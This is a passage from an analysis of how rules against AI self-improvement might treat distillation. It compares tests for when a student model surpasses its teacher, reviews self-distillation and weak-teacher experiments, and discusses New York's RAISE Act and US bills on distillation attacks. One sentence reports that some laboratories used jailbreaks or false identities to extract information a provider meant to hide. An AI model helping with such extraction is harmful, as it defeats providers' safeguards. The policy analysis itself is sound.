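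If the regulator left translation off the task list, it would have to decide for every task whether surpassing the teacher at it matters. After enough of these decisions, the any-win test would become a dangerous-capability test that covers more tasks.

A definition based on the average also allows the translator, but it can hide a large gain in hacking. Suppose a hacking specialist starts as a copy of the teacher in the worked pair, then gains 30 points in hacking and loses 8 in each of the other four areas. Its average is 55.2, below the teacher's 55.6, so the definition allows it.

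The result is different under effective compute, where the same student narrowly surpasses its teacher. At the invented conversion rates used earlier for the worked pair, its 30-point lead in hacking is equivalent to a thousand times the teacher's computation, and the geometric mean across all five areas is 1.06. If the student had lost 9 points in each of the other areas instead of 8, the mean would have been about 0.9, and it would not have surpassed its teacher. Because such a small change reverses the result, this definition gives little protection against a student that specializes in hacking.

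Only the dangerous-capability test separates the two students for the right reason. It forbids the hacker and allows the translator, whatever their averages are.

Some of a specialist's lead over its teacher may predate distillation. In the experiment with visual agents, the 27-billion-parameter teacher scored only 25% on one task, and the 9-billion-parameter student scored higher even before distillation. Comparing only the finished student with its teacher would exaggerate how much distillation helped.

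### Self-distillation and the weakness of dominance

For the experiment at Apple, Zhang and colleagues collected about 10,000 programming problems and had each model write one solution per problem. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether any solution was correct. Then they trained each model on its own solutions.

The student learned from a modified version of its teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't simply reproduce the teacher. The researchers usually raised the teacher's temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, and also cut off the least likely tokens.

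Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one continuation is right. At a "fork", such as the beginning of a function, several approaches could work. A low temperature helps the model avoid wrong continuations at locks but prevents it from exploring at forks, while a high temperature does the reverse. Training on the altered samples removes most of the wrong continuations at locks while keeping several options open at forks.

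A regulator would have good evidence that the student is better at competitive programming than the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and that poor settings on the original don't explain most of the student's lead. The researchers tried many temperatures on the original, and its best score was 43.5%, which reduces the student's lead from 12.9 points to 11.8. The original also solved only 53.5% of the problems when it had five attempts at each, while the student solved 55.3% with one attempt and 71.6% with five.

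The results are less clear across other subjects. Zhang and colleagues also tested five of their models on two years of a maths contest, Python and shell programming, two tests of understanding code, and general knowledge. The next table combines those seven scores with LiveCodeBench v6.

| Model | Change on LiveCodeBench v6 | Scores that rose, out of 8 | Average change over all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
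| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +7.5 | 3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +3.3 | 5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +12.9 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | +2.1 | 2 | −0.4 |

The any-win test forbids all five students, while dominance allows them all. A plain average forbids three and allows two, even though the developer used essentially the same method each time. The average allows Qwen3-4B-Instruct mainly because its shell programming score fell by almost 16 points.

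Some of the losses that keep these students legal under dominance are trivial. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's Python score fell from 95.1% to 94.5%, a difference of one problem out of 164. That loss alone would prevent it from dominating its earlier self, despite its 12.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench. Llama's losses in maths are partly due to format, because the student often wrote a block of code and never gave the numerical answer. If a tester fixed the format problem and Llama's maths scores returned to their old level, it would trail only in general knowledge, by 0.1 points, and would still be legal.

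The version of dominance that ignores statistically insignificant losses would be much stricter. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's biggest loss was 1.8 points on a test of predicting code output. With 800 questions, that loss would not be significant if the two versions disagreed on a tenth of them. The other losses were all below 1 point. The student would then dominate its teacher, and the rule would forbid the distillation.

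### Weaker teachers and automatic checkers

A developer that has no stronger model to learn from can use self-distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes learning from weaker models instead, since training expert teachers at the student's scale is expensive. A rule against self-improvement would therefore have to address weak teachers at the frontier, where the consequences are greatest.

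Ordinary on-policy distillation is poorly suited to this job because it pulls the student towards the teacher's own answers. Park and colleagues instead let an automatic checker decide what the student should learn, and use the teacher to speed up the learning. They compare the teacher with an earlier version of itself to find out how reinforcement learning changed its preferences between tokens. Their method, on-policy reverse distillation, then adjusts the student by

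$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

where $g$ is the adjustment that the checker alone would make to the student's scores for the next token, $d$ is the direction in which the teacher's preferences changed, with a length of 1, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5.

Suppose adjustments have only two dimensions, the checker's adjustment is $(3, 4)$, and the teacher's direction is $(1, 0)$. The new adjustment is $(4.5, 4)$, so the student moves 50% further in the teacher's direction. If the checker's adjustment is $(-3, 4)$, the result is $(-4.5, 4)$, and the student moves further away from the teacher. If the checker's adjustment is zero, the teacher adds nothing. The teacher can therefore change how fast the student learns, but the checker's rewards still determine what counts as success.

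The next table compares this method with copying the teacher and with using only the checker. The scores for trained students are averages over five checkpoints.

| Subject | Teacher | Student before training | Copying only | Checker only | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 44.7 | 5.0 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 55.2 |
| Coding | 38.2 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
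| Using visual tools | 67.7 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

In maths and logic, the student beat its teacher on all four tests in each subject, so every definition of surpassing that uses these scores would forbid it. In coding, the student won three of the four tests and lost the other by 0.05 points. A definition based on the average score would forbid this student, but one based on dominance would allow it because of that one loss.

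With visual tools, the student averaged 0.2 points below its teacher over the five checkpoints, but its final checkpoint scored higher than the teacher on all four kinds of task.

Even a very weak teacher can produce a much stronger student. An early version of one teacher solved only 29% of a set of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, but its student soon reached about 88%. A rule that approved training runs because the teacher was weak would have approved this one.

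The "forbidden" verdicts for weak teachers could apply even if training had no effect on the student. A frontier model that learns from a much smaller one probably beats it at nearly everything, including hacking, before training starts. In these cases, a regulator who wants to measure improvement should compare the student with its own starting model, or with the best model available on a chosen date, instead of the teacher.

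#### Copying first, then practising

Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher without further help from the teacher. Park and colleagues also tested KDRL, an older method that combines the teacher's guidance with a checker. They gradually reduced the teacher's influence to zero, so the student finished training with only the checker.

In maths, the KDRL student averaged 44.0% and beat its teacher on all four tests. In coding, it averaged 36.3% to the teacher's 38.2% and beat the teacher on only one of four tests. The same recipe therefore produces a forbidden student in maths and a permitted one in coding. The outcome also depends on model size. Even with reverse distillation, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored only 33.6% on a maths contest, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 52.3%.

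A rule would have to apply explicitly to the finished model. If it applied only to the distillation stage, a developer could copy the teacher, pass the test, and then use reinforcement learning to surpass the teacher. The developer could argue, correctly under a narrow definition, that the reinforcement learning stage isn't distillation.

#### Which teacher a merged student must not surpass

The verdicts in the table are based on comparing a merged student with its best single teacher. Park and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. When they merged the four puzzle specialists with ordinary on-policy distillation, the student averaged 43.1%, below the 44.7% that the four teachers averaged when each was tested only on its own puzzle.

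By that comparison, the student fell short of its teachers. But each teacher would probably do badly on the three puzzles it didn't specialize in. If the best specialist, which scored 57.5% on its own puzzle, did no better on the others than the student had before training, it would average about 17% across all four. The merged student would then score far higher overall than any of its teachers.

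Chains of distillation cause a similar problem inside a single company. Interconnects describes the training of Z.ai's GLM-5 as a series of stages for reasoning, work with tools and general skills, with distillation across the stages. If each stage counts as a student and an earlier stage as its teacher, the any-win test would forbid the company from finishing its own model, because every stage is meant to improve something. Comparing only the finished model with an outside baseline would avoid this, but it would allow drift from small gains in each generation.

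### Gains that a dangerous-capability test would miss

A relative dangerous-capability test would permit a student that beats its teacher by 13 points in maths, as the one trained with reverse distillation did, as long as the student is no better than its teacher at anything on the danger list. It would also permit further gains in maths, science, translation or law. The test is a reasonable choice if the regulator mainly worries about weapons and hacking.

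It is riskier for a rule against self-improvement, because general gains can eventually make a model better at AI research. Suppose a research project has five steps that succeed or fail independently, and a model must complete all of them without help. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it finishes about 17% of projects. At 85% per step, it finishes about 44%. A modest improvement in general reliability can therefore more than double the number of projects a model completes.

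Apple's self-distilled models fall near this boundary. Programming is a large part of AI research, so a 12.9-point gain in competitive programming might raise a student's score on a research test. But contest problems are short and well defined, and the student may be no better at choosing experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn measure separately. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their models on AI research, so we don't know which side of the boundary they fall on.

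The regulator could add coding, maths and science to the list of dangerous capabilities, but the test would then forbid most of the useful students. A direct test of AI research ability would allow the student to improve in other ways until those improvements made it better at AI research.

### Rules based on parentage

Regulators could avoid measuring whether a student has surpassed its teacher by listing certain powerful models and regulating every model descended from them. An inspector would look for a listed model's outputs in the student's training data. A developer couldn't avoid the rule by making the student fail a test, and the rule would also cover an inexpensive copy of a dangerous teacher.

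New York's legislature passed a narrower rule of this kind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million; or
- a model made by distilling one of those models, at a computing cost above $5 million.

The Act didn't ban either kind of model. Before deploying one, a large developer had to write a safety plan and take precautions against severe harm. The developer couldn't deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

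#### What the distillation clause would have covered

The Act defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". That wording leaves out many of the seven practices. Self-distillation at equal size doesn't produce a smaller model, and neither does using a weak teacher to train a larger successor. A translation specialist probably wouldn't have capabilities similar to its teacher's. Reverse distillation might not count as supervised learning, because it relies on the checker's rewards.

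The teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 definition, so a student's student was not covered unless it met that definition too.

The clause therefore best fitted faithful copies, which a ban on surpassing the teacher would permit. It also required comparing the two models, since someone would have to decide whether their capabilities were "similar or equivalent", and the Act gave no method for doing so. A student much better than its teacher might even have been exempt, if a court decided that the two were no longer similar.

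The $5 million minimum would have excluded most students. That sum buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed. By the same estimate, the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier accounting example would cost about $1 million, even counting all its original training. The law's duties also applied only to large developers, which had already spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's best model would have made a frontier model without taking on those duties.

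#### The amended law

Legislators later removed the distillation clause from the Act. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the changes bring the law closer to California's.

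The amended text from the New York State Senate covers broad, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer applies to an earlier model. The text does not mention distillation or the computation used for a teacher. A student now counts as a frontier model only if its own training is large enough. At the same rough prices, that much training would cost about $140 million rather than $5 million.

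Neither version would cover Apple's experiment. Based on the published training settings, self-distilling Qwen3-30B-Instruct took at most about 10^20 operations. That is a millionth of the New York threshold and a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

#### Comparing students with people

A US bill uses human ability as the baseline instead. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so.

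This test is absolute, so the teacher's ability doesn't affect the result. But the wording about easy modification could matter for distillation. If a round of self-distillation that takes little compute would move a model past the threshold, the ban might already apply to the model before anyone ran that round.

### The dispute over broad distillation bans

Most of the current political argument is about companies that copy a rival's model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, and that the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day. The bill would create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them. It targets the people who extract a model's abilities and doesn't restrict every model descended from the original.

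FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, argues that China uses distillation to get around export controls on AI chips, because copying an American model takes less computation than training an equivalent one. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, adds that a student may keep a frontier model's abilities but lose its safeguards. It also doubts that existing laws can stop large state-backed campaigns. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further measures, including policy that links these attacks to access to advanced chips.

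These are good reasons to act against deception and theft, but not against distillation itself. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but thinks it defines model extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. LawAI, a legal research organisation, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a narrower approach under discussion, an October proposal for NIST to help counter foreign campaigns.

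A rule against self-improvement has a different target from laws against stealing models, which would leave all seven practices open to a developer that used its own teachers. A company that distils its own best model steals nothing and breaks nobody's terms of service, but it could be running the loop that a rule against self-improvement is meant to stop.

#### Lambert's warning

Lambert argues in an essay that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with abuse of a company's service. Some Chinese laboratories have used jailbreaks or false identities to get information that a provider meant to hide. Lambert wants to stop this but would call it jailbreaking or abuse instead.

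The essay gives several examples to show that ordinary distillation is common. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from open-weight Chinese models. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build at the research institute Ai2, learned from a mix of open and closed models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." Providers' terms generally forbid customers from using the service to build competing models, but providers have rarely enforced them. A law that treated every breach of those terms as model extraction could therefore affect a large part of the industry.

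Lambert expects Western academics and small companies to lose the most. They depend heavily on Chinese open models, and building widely used replacements would take more than six months. Researchers might move to closed services or leave the field in the meantime. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but thinks legal uncertainty and paperwork could drive out small contributors. Chinese companies would probably continue regardless.

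Lambert builds open models, so he has a stake in the outcome. The warning is still persuasive for a rule that covers every descendant, because the number of descendants grows quickly. If every model had ten students, one listed model would have 1,110 descendants within three generations, and the original teacher might have contributed almost nothing to some of them.

Tracing those descendants would also be hard. Lambert asks whether the last model in the olmOCR chain, which learned only from a specialist's output, counts as distilled from GPT. The New York clause would have excluded that last model unless the specialist was itself a huge model, while a rule covering every descendant would include it. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points to "teacher ambiguity" when developers learn from open models. Even if a student has no direct link to Claude or GPT, its open teacher may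 have learned from one of them, and the student's developer may have no way of knowing.

The essay also cites investor Kevin Xu's argument for leaving Chinese distillation alone. Chinese companies that depend on copying may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead, and cutting them off could force them to learn those techniques. This assumes that copying keeps a student behind its teacher. Park and colleagues' results show that a student with more capacity and a good automatic checker can learn from a weaker model and then surpass it. A company could therefore use distillation to catch up and other methods to get ahead.

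A minimum cost, like New York's $5 million, would address much of Lambert's concern, because few academic projects spend that much on one training run. But it would also exempt cheap self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained on a single group of eight chips, and a frontier company could repeat that kind of training as often as it liked without any run reaching the minimum. A minimum based on the developer's total spending, or on the ability of the student's starting model, would better distinguish university researchers from frontier companies.
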